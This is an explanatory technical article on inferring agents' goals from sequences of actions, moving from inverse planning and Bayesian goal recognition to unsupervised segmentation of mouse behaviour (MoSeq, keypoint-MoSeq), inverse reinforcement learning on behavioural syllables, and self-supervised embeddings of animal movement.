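# Learning representations of behaviour patterns from sequences for inferring goals

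## The problem of inferring goals from observed actions

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. The record, called a trajectory, is a sequence of states (the situations the agent passed through) and actions (what it did in each). In goal recognition, a much-studied version of the task, the observer is given a list of candidate goals and picks the one that best explains the trajectory, often before the agent has finished. Without a list, the observer has to come up with the goal and express it as a target state, a numerical score for each state or a sentence.

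*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be an erratic walker, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. All three explanations fit what a bystander saw. To choose between them, the bystander needs assumptions about how erratic people are and how often their goals change, and a method for inferring goals has to quantify those assumptions.

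Work on the problem goes back to the 1970s. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) described BELIEVER, a psychological theory of how people understand others' actions by finding the goal and fitting the actions into a plan. Many early programs matched actions against a plan library, a hand-written set of known plans, and Kautz (1991) wrote that nearly all such work handled one kind of recognition in one domain, such as story understanding. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. *What's the Context?*, by Masters and Vered, reports that by 2010 three groups had independently replaced the library with a model of the world and a planner. Baker and colleagues call their version inverse planning. Newer systems such as *IntentVLM*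 (2026) start from video and can name goals that are not on a predefined list.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

A traveller stands in the middle of a long station concourse, ten steps from exit A at one end and ten steps from exit B at the other. Her state is the spot where she stands, and her two actions are a step toward A and a step toward B. If she wants to leave through A, a reward function can express this goal by scoring every step −1 until she does. Baker and colleagues used the same method in their experiments, giving the agent a small penalty for each move through a maze until it reached its goal, so that the best plan was the shortest path. The traveller's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

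Together these pieces make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of then moving to state s′, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The probabilities p are the dynamics of the environment. In the concourse they are trivial, since a step toward A always brings the traveller one step nearer to A. They are not trivial for a bird in a crosswind, which can push it off course.

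The value of an action takes in everything that follows from it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here γ is the discount factor, the sum runs over possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′. The traveller example has no discounting (γ = 1). If she starts d steps from exit A, walking straight there takes d steps, but stepping toward B first makes it d + 2, because she wastes one step and needs another to undo it.

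An agent that always took the best action would never make that mistake. Real agents do, and an observer who gave mistakes a probability of zero would rule out the true goal at the first slip. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann policy, under which better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent in state s. As the temperature τ falls toward zero, the agent always takes the best action, and as τ grows, the choice becomes close to uniformly random. The traveller's two actions differ in value by 2, so she steps the right way with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2/τ)), which is 0.8 when τ is about 1.4 and 0.6 when τ is about 4.9. Many papers write the formula with β = 1/τ instead and call β the agent's rationality, so a high β means a consistent agent.

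The randomness can be interpreted in more than one way. Rawat and Rust show that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula but interpreted it differently. In the economists' version, the agent chooses optimally, partly for reasons the observer cannot see. In the IRL literature, the policy itself is random. A traveller's step back toward B could be a mistake or a response to spotting a friend, and the temperature parameter accounts for both.

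### From steps back to goals

Now take an observer who does not know which exit the traveller wants and thinks the two equally likely. The observer assumes that she steps toward her own exit with probability 0.8, and sees her step toward A, toward A again, and then toward B. Bayes' rule says how to combine the evidence with the prior, the probability each goal had before the first step:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

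If she wants A, the three steps have probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If she wants B, they have probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The priors are equal and cancel, which leaves odds of 4 to 1 for exit A, or a probability of 0.8.

A second observer watches the same three steps but assumes that the traveller goes the right way only 60% of the time. The two products are now 0.144 and 0.096, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the probability of exit A is 0.6. One step toward B cancels one step toward A, so only the remaining step counts as evidence, and its weight depends entirely on how consistent the observer assumes the traveller to be. An observer who assumed that she goes the right way 99% of the time would give exit A a probability of 0.99.

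The inference also depends on the prior probability of each goal. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives nearer goals a higher prior, on the assumption that agents tend to choose goals close to them. If exit A started as a 2 to 1 favourite because it was nearer, the first observer would end at 8 to 1.

In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating a person's consistency hurts reward inference more than underestimating it. The paper also proves that once a person has made a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the concourse example, when a traveller who wants B takes one stray step toward A, the observer who assumes 80% consistency multiplies the likelihood of B by 0.2, and the observer who assumes 99% multiplies it by 0.01.

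Assuming the wrong kind of error can harm goal inference more than assuming the wrong amount. A Boltzmann policy models unsystematic slips, but people also err systematically. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their horizon. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann policy concludes that the far reward cannot be much larger than the near one. Across the paper's test environments, the harm from assuming the wrong type of irrationality far outweighed any difference that the irrationalities themselves made. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) uses a different error model, in which the agent usually takes its intended action but, with a small fixed probability, takes a random one instead. Disastrous slips are then as likely as harmless ones, whereas a Boltzmann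 policy makes worse mistakes rarer.

The actions an agent could have taken but did not are also evidence about its goal. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, paused each animation partway, and asked which goal the dot was heading for. When the wall in the maze had a gap and the dot walked around the wall, people judged goal B less likely than when the wall was solid, since a dot heading for B would have cut through the gap. The dot's path was the same in both cases, so an observer who saw only the path and not the maze could not have drawn that conclusion.

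### Patterns of behaviour and the goals behind them

Two travellers heading for the same exit rarely leave matching records. One may take ten steps while the other wanders for sixteen, and they may walk at different speeds or pass the ticket machines on different sides. Qiao and Beling (2013), in *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model*, tried the obvious way of comparing such records by writing each trajectory as one long vector (first state, first action, second state, second action and so on) and measuring the distance between vectors. This method requires trajectories of equal length, and a single pause near the start shifts every later entry out of alignment.

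Researchers are therefore interested in representations, which are compact descriptions that keep what matters about a trajectory and drop the rest. A representation can be a label, a reward function or an embedding, which is a vector placed so that similar behaviour lies close together. Some methods first segment the trajectory, cutting it into consecutive pieces and assigning each piece to one pattern. Experts could in principle write such descriptions by hand, but Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019) argue in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* that intentions, like images, are hard to describe this way, and that hand-made models are often biased or plainly wrong. This is the argument for learning the description from data.

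A behaviour pattern is something an agent does repeatedly, while a goal is what it is trying to bring about. The two do not correspond one to one, so a learned description of behaviour is not enough to identify the goal. Baker and colleagues give the example of a head chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs, which could be for either a frittata or a soufflé. An algorithm that sorted kitchen recordings could identify "fetching eggs" without error and still not determine which dish the eggs were for.

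Different sequences of actions can also achieve the same goal. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) used a planner to find five different ways to build a particular tower of four lettered blocks in a block-stacking puzzle. They deleted half the actions from each plan at random and gave the rest to a leading goal recogniser, which identified the right tower for one plan out of five. Standard test sets do not reveal this weakness because they do not include several different plans for the same goal.

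Reward functions seem closer to goals than labels or vectors are, so Qiao and Beling used them as representations. They estimated a reward function for each simulated agent and grouped the agents by it, which in their tests worked better than grouping by raw states and actions. But they also point out that the grouping can succeed when the agents are not rational and their precise goals cannot be recovered. A reward function that sorts agents well may therefore be only a good summary of their habits, especially since many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

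### What a method takes for granted

Masters and Vered counted 20 assumptions in research on goal recognition, many of them unstated. They noticed that when a paper doesn't specify an assumption, the simplest option usually applies. The following assumptions most affect what we can infer about goals from a result.

- What the observer sees. The data may be full states, actions alone, positions from a tracking tag or raw video. Events may be missing, and some recorded events may never have happened. Masters and Vered warn that "noise" in this literature sometimes means false recordings and sometimes means real but inefficient behaviour, and a method built for one need not cope with the other.
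- Whether the dynamics are known. Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues, in *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition*, define the standard problem by four ingredients: a model of the environment, a starting state, a set of possible goals and a sequence of observations. Methods that do without the model generally need a great deal of recorded behaviour, or a simulator, to make up for it.
- Whether goals stay fixed. Most methods assume one unchanging goal. Baker and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent may switch goals after any action, and in the maze experiment that version matched people's judgements best, with the chance of a switch set at 0.25. The price is memory: the likelier a switch, the less the early steps count.
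- One agent or many. Other agents change what an action means, and so does an audience. The default is an agent that does not know or care that anyone is watching. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) adds that earlier work also pinned the observer in place, with no way to move for a better view.
- How close to rational the agent is. "Rational" can mean perfectly efficient or merely sensitive to cost. The costs are usually the observer's own, too, so a walker who likes the scenic route looks confused to an observer who counts only minutes.
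- Whether the set of goals is closed. Most methods assume that the true goal is on the list. If the concourse has a third exit that the observer has never heard of, the probabilities of A and B will still add up to 1. Maynard and colleagues trained some networks with exactly five outputs, one for each destination on a map, and another that gave a probability to every square of the map and so could handle destinations it had not met in training.
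- What labels exist. With the true goal marked on past trajectories, a method can learn to predict it. Without labels a method can only group similar behaviour, and somebody has to work out afterwards what the groups mean.

### Scoring an inference

True goals are often unavailable, especially for animals. Researchers then usually test a model by how well it predicts actions. They fit the model to some trajectories and add up the log probabilities it assigns to the actions in trajectories they set aside. This total, the held-out log-likelihood, is normally negative, and higher values mean better predictions.

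Suppose a new traveller in the concourse takes ten steps, eight toward A and two toward B. An observer who does not know her exit and assumes 80% consistency gives that exact sequence a log-likelihood of −5.7. Assuming 60% gives −6.5, and treating every step as a coin toss gives −6.9, so a fairly consistent traveller with a destination fits the data best. On the earlier three steps (A, A, B), the order reverses and the coin toss scores best. Three steps are too few to show that she is going anywhere in particular. A good score is also evidence only about conditions like those in the data, since an agent may behave quite differently in a new situation.

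When the true goals are known, the natural measure is accuracy by fraction of the trajectory observed. The tester reveals the first 20% of each trajectory, then more, and counts at each stage how often the top-ranked goal is the true one. For travellers who take five steps and step the right way 80% of the time, the best guess is correct 80% of the time after one step, 90% after three and 94% after five. An early correct answer is more useful than a late one, particularly to someone who wants to help or intervene. Unlike log-likelihood, accuracy does not measure how well an observer judges its own certainty. Observers who assume 60% and 80% consistency both name the exit with more steps toward it, so their accuracy is identical even if one of them is badly overconfident or underconfident.

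Published figures have to be read carefully because the definitions vary. Abdelwahed and colleagues, following common practice in planning research, remove actions at random from the whole plan, so "30% observed" can include the final move. Their accuracy measure also counts every wrong goal correctly rejected, so a recogniser that names a single wrong goal out of 20 candidates still scores 90%. When they showed their recogniser 10% of the actions and required it to be right on all five plans for a goal, its accuracy was 76%, but only 13% of the goals it selected were correct.

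## Mouse movement units found without labels, and what they say about motives

Nobody knows the goal of a mouse exploring an empty box. Neuroscientists who film such mice usually begin by segmenting the recordings. Motion Sequencing (MoSeq), a method from 2015, cuts a recording into pieces that mostly last less than a second, such as a rear, a turn or a pause. It uses regularities in the movement to sort these pieces into recurring types, called syllables, without human labels.

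Syllables help with goal inference only if their order reflects what the animal wants. The review *A paradigm shift in translational psychiatry through rodent neuroethology* (2023) describes this as an assumption of ethology (the study of animal behaviour), which holds that the brain arranges stereotyped movements into sequences that fit the animal's changing needs and goals. MoSeq builds the stereotyped movements into its model, but their link to needs and goals requires separate evidence.

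### How MoSeq finds syllables

The original version of MoSeq uses a depth camera above the arena, which measures the height of each visible point on the mouse. Software centres the mouse in every frame and turns it to face the same way. In *Towards Preclinical Validation of Arbaclofen (R-baclofen) Treatment for 16p11.2 Deletion Syndrome*, a drug study in mice, each aligned frame is 80 by 80 pixels. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the images vary most, reduces those 6,400 values to 10 that represent the mouse's pose and keep about 90% of the variance.

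The model that turns poses into syllables is an autoregressive hidden Markov model (AR-HMM). "Hidden" refers to the syllable, which the camera does not record, and "autoregressive" means that the model predicts each pose from the poses just before it. Weinreb, Pearl and colleagues (2024), in *Keypoint-MoSeq*, write it as two rules, where z_t is the syllable and x_t the pose in frame t:

z_{t+1} | z_t ~ Categorical(π_{z_t})

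x_t | z_t, x_{t−L}, …, x_{t−1} ~ Normal(A_{z_t} [x_{t−L}, …, x_{t−1}] + b_{z_t}, Q_{z_t})

Under the first rule, the next syllable depends only on the current one, and π_i lists the probabilities of staying in syllable i or moving to each of the others. Under the second rule, each syllable has its own linear model of movement. The matrix A and the vector b predict the next pose from the last L poses, and Q describes how far the real pose tends to stray from that prediction. A syllable is therefore a way of moving rather than a posture. As a mouse rears, one syllable's model predicts the rise from frame to frame. When the mouse starts to come down, that model predicts badly and another does better, so the most probable label changes.

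The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the recipes. It also estimates how many syllables there are, and researchers usually discard the very rare ones. The timescale, however, comes from the user. The prior for row i of the transition table is

π_i ~ Dirichlet(αβ_1, …, αβ_i + κ, …, αβ_N)

where the β's reflect how common each syllable is overall, α sets how strongly they count, and κ, the stickiness, adds extra weight to staying in the same syllable. Suppose the video runs at 30 frames per second. If the probability of staying is 0.5 per frame, the median syllable lasts one frame, or 33 milliseconds. If it is 0.94, the median is 12 frames, or 400 milliseconds.

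In *The dynamic state of a prefrontal–hypothalamic–midbrain circuit commands behavioral transitions*, neuroscientists set κ so that the median syllable duration matched the timing of abrupt changes that a separate algorithm had found in the data. Weinreb and colleagues aimed for a median of 400 milliseconds in mice. When they varied the target in fruit flies, the same fast walk was divided into six units per stride, then two, then one. The length of a unit therefore depends partly on what the researcher wants to study, and someone interested in goals might well want longer units than someone interested in gait.

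### Jitter in tracked body points

Depth cameras are hard to deploy and sensitive to reflections, so many laboratories use ordinary video and a neural network that marks body points, or keypoints, in each frame. MoSeq failed on such data, producing syllables that switched much faster than the mouse changed its behaviour.

Weinreb and colleagues found that jitter in the keypoints caused the failure. They tracked two ears and six points along the back, and the coordinates kept fluctuating even while a mouse sat still for five seconds. Cameras at different angles recorded the same overall path for a body part, but the fast fluctuations were uncorrelated between cameras, so the mouse could not have caused them. People who marked the same frames by hand disagreed by about as much as the tracker fluctuated.

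The AR-HMM has no term for measurement error. If the tail point jumps for one frame, the pose jumps too, and because the software aligns the mouse by the line from tail to nose, all the other points appear to rotate. Such a jump is very improbable under the current syllable, so a change of syllable becomes the best explanation. Smoothing the coordinates beforehand did not solve the problem because it blurred the real transitions as well as the false ones.

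Keypoint-MoSeq replaces the AR-HMM with a switching linear dynamical system. This model keeps both rules above and adds a third, which in its standard form is

y_t | x_t ~ Normal(C x_t + d, S)

Here y_t stands for the tracked coordinates, C and d convert a pose into coordinates, and S is the measurement noise. The pose is now hidden too, so the fitting procedure estimates it together with the syllable. Keypoint-MoSeq also estimates the animal's location and heading separately from its pose, and gives each body point its own noise level in each frame. The initial noise scale is set from the tracker's confidence score for each point, and is about 1 at a confidence of 0.9 and about 99 at 0.2. When one point jumps and the other seven move smoothly, the model can attribute the jump to tracking error without changing the syllable.

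A model this flexible might find syllables even in data that has none. To check, Weinreb and colleagues fitted models to artificial keypoints generated from a single linear system, without syllables. The models did not find distinct syllables.

### Tests of the boundaries

In the open-field recordings, keypoint-MoSeq found 25 syllables that people could easily tell apart. Weinreb and colleagues compared it with three other methods, B-SOiD, VAME and MotionMapper, which describe each frame by the movement around it and then cluster the frames. B-SOiD uses measures of pose and movement, VAME uses the internal code of a recurrent neural network, and MotionMapper uses the frequencies at which the body parts oscillate. The states found by these three methods had median durations of 33 to 100 milliseconds, or one to three video frames, compared with about 400 milliseconds for keypoint-MoSeq. The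 researchers set keypoint-MoSeq's duration themselves, so it is not evidence in that method's favour. The other methods' short durations are more informative, because they persisted across a wide range of settings.

Measurements that none of the models had received provide a better test. Five mice wore motion sensors on their heads for about 50 hours of recording. Sudden changes in the head's acceleration and rotation tended to coincide with the transitions keypoint-MoSeq found, and coincided less or not at all with the transitions other methods found. The difference was clearest in rearing, where keypoint-MoSeq typically marked two transitions per rear, one on the way in and one on the way out, while B-SOiD marked five to ten.

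The researchers also used recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. The recordings came from the dorsolateral striatum, a brain area that helps select actions. Dopamine usually rose at the start of a keypoint-MoSeq syllable but was usually flat at the start of a state from one of the other methods. When the researchers aligned the dopamine signal to random moments inside each state instead of its start, the average curves changed for keypoint-MoSeq but changed little for the other methods. The boundaries found by the other methods were therefore often no more informative than random moments.

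These results all concern when one movement ends and the next begins. Weinreb and colleagues caution that a method that places these boundaries better does not necessarily capture the content of behaviour better, and all four methods did equally well on coarse measures of movement. Keypoint-MoSeq agreed better with human annotations, but only modestly overall. Its advantage was clearest in recordings of pairs of mice, where every run had at least one syllable specific to each of mounting, investigation and attack. Each of the other methods consistently found only one of the three.

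Fits that start from different random seeds also divide the same recording into slightly different syllables. The researchers could not rank these fits by held-out log-likelihood, which is infeasible to compute for this model. Instead, they scored each of 20 fits by how well its movement recipes explained the poses that the other fits had inferred, which favours a fit close to the consensus. They also suggest repeating later analyses on all the fits, which seems wise for anyone inferring goals from syllables.

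The syllables found also depend on the camera. A single rearing syllable in two-dimensional data split into six when the researchers used three-dimensional keypoints. Even a depth camera, filming from above, captures only the top two-thirds of the mouse's body, according to *Q&A: Understanding the composition of behavior* (2019).

### One movement, several purposes

In *Social context restructures behavioral syntax in mice*, Ritter, Shipley and colleagues (2025) looked at whether syllables reveal what a mouse is doing in relation to another mouse. They filmed 20 female mice alone and, four weeks later, in pairs from different cages. Keypoint-MoSeq found 32 syllables, and the researchers gave seven of them names containing the word "unclear". Being in a pair changed how often mice used eight syllables, mostly stationary ones. The overall mix of syllables also clearly separated mice in pairs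 from mice alone, so syllable use is sensitive to the animal's situation.

The syllables were much less informative about particular social acts. The researchers defined approach, leaving and contact by the distance between the mice, and looked for three-syllable sequences, lasting about a second, that went with each act. Two families of sequences accounted for nearly all the large changes in distance. One was usually a left turn followed by a run forward, and the other a right turn followed by movement. But both families occurred when a mouse approached its companion and when it left, so neither could be used to distinguish approach from leaving.

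The model's design helps explain this result. Keypoint-MoSeq separates location and heading from pose, and its syllables describe one mouse at a time, so the syllable for a left turn or a run forward is the same wherever the other mouse is. To infer a mouse's motive, an observer needs to see the other mouse too, just as observers in Baker and colleagues' maze experiment needed to see the wall as well as the dot's path. Ritter and colleagues suggest modelling the poses of both mice jointly, though that would take far more data because each combination of syllables is rare.

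Sometimes a movement nearly reveals an animal's goal. When Weinreb and colleagues applied keypoint-MoSeq to rats in a cage with a lever and a water spout, one syllable was specific to lever pressing. An observer could make a good guess at the rat's goal from that syllable, but only if they already knew from another source what the lever did.

### Inferring rewards from the order of syllables

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply IRL to sequences of syllables. Their data come from an experiment by Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in which mice explored an arena that offered no explicit rewards. A depth camera recorded the mice's movement, and a sensor recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum. Wu and colleagues treat each syllable as a state and the next syllable as the action, so a mouse that stops sniffing and starts grooming is in the state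 "sniffing" and takes the action "grooming". The dataset has ten states, ten actions and 159 sequences.

Markowitz and colleagues had found that a simulated agent with dopamine as its reward reproduced the transitions between syllables. Wu and colleagues reasoned that IRL, which infers rewards from behaviour, should therefore recover a reward that resembles dopamine.

Most IRL methods estimate a single number for each state and action. Dopamine, though, varies each time a mouse makes the same transition, so Wu and colleagues estimate a distribution of rewards. Fitting only the average would miss differences in risk: a reward that is always 1 has the same mean as one that is 0 or 2 with equal chance, but a cautious animal would prefer the steady one. Their method compares entire distributions of the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards along a sequence. If F_E(z) is the probability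 that the mouse's return is at most z, and F_π(z) is the same probability for the model's policy, the loss is

∫ max(F_E(z) − F_π(z), 0) dz

The loss is zero when, for every possible return, the mouse is no more likely than the model to get that return or less. The algorithm adjusts the rewards to reduce this loss, then adjusts the policy to do well under those rewards, with extra weight on bad outcomes. It repeats these two steps. In a simulated grid where a cautious agent chose a reliable reward over an erratic one in nine out of ten runs, the method recovered both the high average and the variance of the erratic reward. A Bayesian IRL method that matched only averages missed the variance.

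On the mouse data, the average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine. A version with skewed reward distributions gave the best results and also matched the shape of the dopamine distributions more closely than Bayesian IRL did. The algorithm estimated the rewards from behaviour alone, so the order of syllables carries some information about dopamine. The relationship is weak, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variance. The match in shape is less independent than the match in averages, because Wu and colleagues chose skewed distributions based on earlier findings about dopamine.

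The step from these rewards to motives is harder to defend. Because the action is simply the next state, the mouse's policy is nothing more than the table of transition probabilities π(a | s), and any such table has reward functions that explain it perfectly. Pick any ten numbers h(s), one for each syllable, and set

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + h(s) − γ h(a)

Maximum-entropy IRL, a common version of the method, defines the value of a state as V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / τ) instead of using the value of the best action. Under the reward above, V(s) equals h(s), so Q(s, a) is τ log π(a | s) + h(s), and a Boltzmann policy reproduces the mouse's transitions exactly. If every h is zero, the reward is τ times the logarithm of how often the mouse makes each transition. The same calculation would produce a "reward" for a fixed grooming routine performed by reflex.

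A good fit to the transitions is therefore not evidence that the mouse wanted anything, so the argument depends on the comparison with dopamine. That comparison used other IRL methods as baselines. The transition frequencies themselves would be a more demanding baseline, because if they tracked dopamine equally well, the inferred rewards would add little. Wu and colleagues claim to recover only a reward compatible with the data and their assumptions, not a unique true one. Even a perfect match with dopamine would not show what goal the behaviour served. The ten states do not include the mouse's location or anything in the arena, so a high reward for going from sniffing to running cannot distinguish a mouse looking for food from one looking for a way out.

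### Continuously mixed motifs

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, object to giving each moment a single label, because movements change gradually and a mouse can sniff while it walks. Their method, Motif-based Continuous Dynamics (MCD), describes behaviour as a mixture of motifs whose weights can change gradually. Each motif is a learned function that assigns a number to every combination of state and action. Side grooming, for example, might be a mixture of a grooming motif and a turning motif.

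They tested MCD with 64 motifs on data from the keypoint-MoSeq study of freely moving mice. In 200 short clips annotated by hand, a small neural network predicted six kinds of behaviour more accurately from MCD's motif weights than from keypoint-MoSeq's syllables. The comparison somewhat favours MCD, because the network received 64 numbers per frame from MCD but only the identity of one syllable from keypoint-MoSeq.

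If a smoothly changing description were really a series of discrete states with blurred edges, the mixing should be concentrated around changes of behaviour. Wang and colleagues smoothed the human labels for comparison and found that, away from the changes, one label held 99.8% of the weight. In MCD the largest motif held about 11%, and the weights were spread almost as widely in the middle of a stable behaviour as at its edges. This rules out the simplest version of the blurring explanation. The mouse was not necessarily doing many things at once, though, because the data determine the motifs only up to an invertible linear transformation. Another set of motifs could give the same predictions with the weight concentrated on fewer of them.

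The motifs can also lead to rewards. In the discrete version of MCD, they come from factoring the dynamics of the environment:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ μ(s′) q(s′)

Here φ(s, a) is the list of motif values, μ(s′) is a learned list for the next state, and q(s′) is a reference distribution over states. Wang and colleagues assume that the reward is also a weighted sum of motifs, r(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ w. Putting both expressions into the definition of Q gives

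Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ u, where u = w + γ Σ V(s′) μ(s′) q(s′)

The algorithm chooses u so that a Boltzmann policy makes the recorded actions probable. Subtracting the sum from u leaves w, the weights of the reward. This result depends partly on the assumption that rewards are built from motifs, which rules out many reward functions that would explain the behaviour equally well.

In a simulated grid of nine squares, with a separate task for reaching each square, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. Wang and colleagues then analysed the trajectories of thirsty mice in a branching maze, which another algorithm had already divided into water seeking, home seeking and exploration (a mouse's goal can change within one trajectory). The recovered rewards were highest near the water port for water seeking and around the home cage for home seeking. No true rewards exist for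 these mice, so the researchers made an idealised map with rewards only at the port and the cage, and a small uniform reward for exploration. The recovered rewards had a correlation of about 0.4 with this map, similar to rewards from the earlier method.

In the maze, unlike in the syllable model, a state is a place, so a reward can identify the water port as a goal. Wang and colleagues did not recover rewards for the freely moving mice because the calculation needs V, which they can compute only for a finite list of states and actions. The mice's movements don't form such a list, since their body points can move at any speed in any direction.

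## Animal movement embeddings tested on facts withheld from training

Wang and colleagues compared their motifs with syllables by testing which better helped a small neural network predict human labels. Researchers now score most embeddings of animal movement with a similar test. The embeddings come from self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled recordings by solving a task whose answers are in the recordings, such as filling in hidden frames or predicting the next second of movement. Performance on this task is a poor measure of the embedding, because a network can predict the next few frames well and miss all slower patterns. There is also no correct embedding to compare it with.

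Sun, Marks and colleagues (2023), in *MABe22*, proposed scoring an embedding by the facts a simple classifier can recover from it. The network first learns from the recordings without access to those facts. The researchers then freeze it, so that it stops changing, and fit a linear model that predicts a fact y, such as the strain of a mouse, from the embedding z. The fitting procedure picks weights w and a constant b that minimise

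Σ (y − wᵀz − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over one set of clips, where λ discourages large weights. The score comes from other clips. The classifier is weak on purpose: if it succeeds, the embedding must already hold the fact in an accessible form, whereas a large network might have worked the fact out for itself.

### The animals and the 72 tasks

The MABe22 recordings come from working biology laboratories.

| Animals | Recordings | Tasks | Examples of tasks |
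|---|---|---|---|
| Three mice in an open arena | 2,614 one-minute clips (video and body points) | 8 | strain, lights on or off, time of day, chasing |
| A rove beetle with an ant or another insect | 11,536 half-minute clips (video) | 14 | type of companion, time since the trial began, grooming |
| 8 to 11 fruit flies in a dish | 968 half-minute clips (body points) | 50 | sex, genetic line, which neurons are active, courtship |

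Some tasks concern actions that experts labelled frame by frame. Most concern experimental conditions, which are on record, whereas annotators can disagree about what counts as a chase. The laboratory filmed the mice through an infrared filter, so the video doesn't show whether the lights are on, but mice are most active in the dark and a good embedding should reflect that. In the beetle recordings, the companion is the beetle's usual host ant, an ant stripped of its pheromones, or an insect the beetle will probably ignore. For the flies, experimenters used light or heat to activate neurons known to control courtship, avoidance or female aggression.

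### Encoders built for human video

Sun and colleagues first tried networks designed for videos of people. The scores below are F1 scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. An F1 score is high only when a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

A masked autoencoder, which hides most of a video and learns to fill in the hidden parts, performed best overall. Trained on the mouse videos, it scored 100 for strain and 98 for lighting, but only 23 for the four labelled actions (chasing, huddling and two kinds of sniffing). MaskFeat, a related method, scored 73 for lighting and 16 for actions. Among the open-competition entries that used body points without video, the best mouse entry scored 72 for strain, 67 for lighting and 24 for actions.

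The perfect score for strain therefore probably reflects the mice's appearance more than their behaviour. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to visual features that disappear when software reduces a video to a few body points. The same caution applies to the beetles. Every video network identified the type of companion almost perfectly, but the companion is visible in the video.

Methods that work well on human video transferred only partly to laboratory animals. In human datasets, different actions tend to have different backgrounds, so a network can often guess the action from a single frame, whereas the laboratory animals all move against the same blank floor. One method, ρBYOL, learns to give similar embeddings to several clips from the same video. Adding clips steadily improves its results on human video but did not on the animals, possibly because a mouse changes its behaviour so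 fast that neighbouring clips show different actions. Yet training ρBYOL on Kinetics-400, a large collection of human videos, instead of on the animal videos raised its score from 18 to 27 on mouse actions and from 62 to 70 on beetle actions, while its score for lighting fell from 97 to 80. The features that help to recognise actions as people define them evidently differ from those that reveal experimental conditions.

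### Two timescales: BAMS

*Relax, it doesn't matter how you get there* (Azabou, Mendelson and colleagues, 2023) presents Bootstrap Across Multiple Scales (BAMS), a method for data on tracked body points, whose movement reflects both brief events, such as a chase, and lifelong traits, such as a mouse's strain. BAMS therefore has two encoders, which use only present and past frames. In the mouse experiments, the short-term encoder covers about 60 frames (two seconds) and the long-term one about 1,200 (40 seconds). Each turns 36 features of one mouse, such as its head orientation, body velocity and joint angles, into 32 numbers, and the two sets of numbers together form the embedding z_t.

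BAMS learns partly by predicting what comes next. Azabou, Mendelson and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier version in *Learning Behavior Representations Through Multi-Timescale Bootstrapping*. It predicted the exact course of the next half-second and came third in the competition on the mouse data. Exact prediction penalises small timing errors heavily. When a mouse looks around by turning its head from side to side, a model that predicts the right movement but starts it slightly too early will be wrong in nearly every frame.

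The 2023 version predicts a histogram instead. For each movement feature i, it estimates how often the feature will fall into each of K = 32 bins over the next second, without saying when. The loss compares the true histogram h with the predicted one ĥ:

D(h_{t,i}, ĥ_{t,i}) = Σ_k (CDF_k(h_{t,i}) − CDF_k(ĥ_{t,i}))²

L_t = Σ_i D(h_{t,i}, ĥ_{t,i})

CDF_k(h) is the share of the histogram that lies in bins 1 to k. Comparing cumulative shares makes the loss smaller when the prediction is closer to the true bin. Suppose there are four bins of running speed and the mouse spends the whole second in bin 2. A model that puts everything in bin 3 gets a loss of 1, and one that puts everything in bin 4 gets a loss of 2. A bin-by-bin comparison would give both errors the same loss.

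The other part of the training pulls moments together within each timescale. For the short-term embedding z^s, the algorithm picks a second moment at most Δ frames away and applies the loss

L_short = ‖ q_s(z^s_t) / ‖q_s(z^s_t)‖ − sg[ z^s_{t+δ} / ‖z^s_{t+δ}‖ ] ‖², with δ between −Δ and Δ

q_s is a small network that predicts one embedding from the other. Dividing by the lengths makes the loss depend only on direction, so it ranges from 0 for embeddings that point the same way to 4 for opposite ones. The sg (stop gradient) means that training treats the second embedding as a fixed target. Otherwise, the network could bring the loss to zero by giving every moment the same embedding.

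The long-term loss, L_long, has the same form, but the second moment can come from anywhere in the clip. The total is

L = L_t + α(L_short + L_long)

where α brings the terms to a similar size. For the mice, BAMS also learns to predict the distances between the animals from their embeddings.

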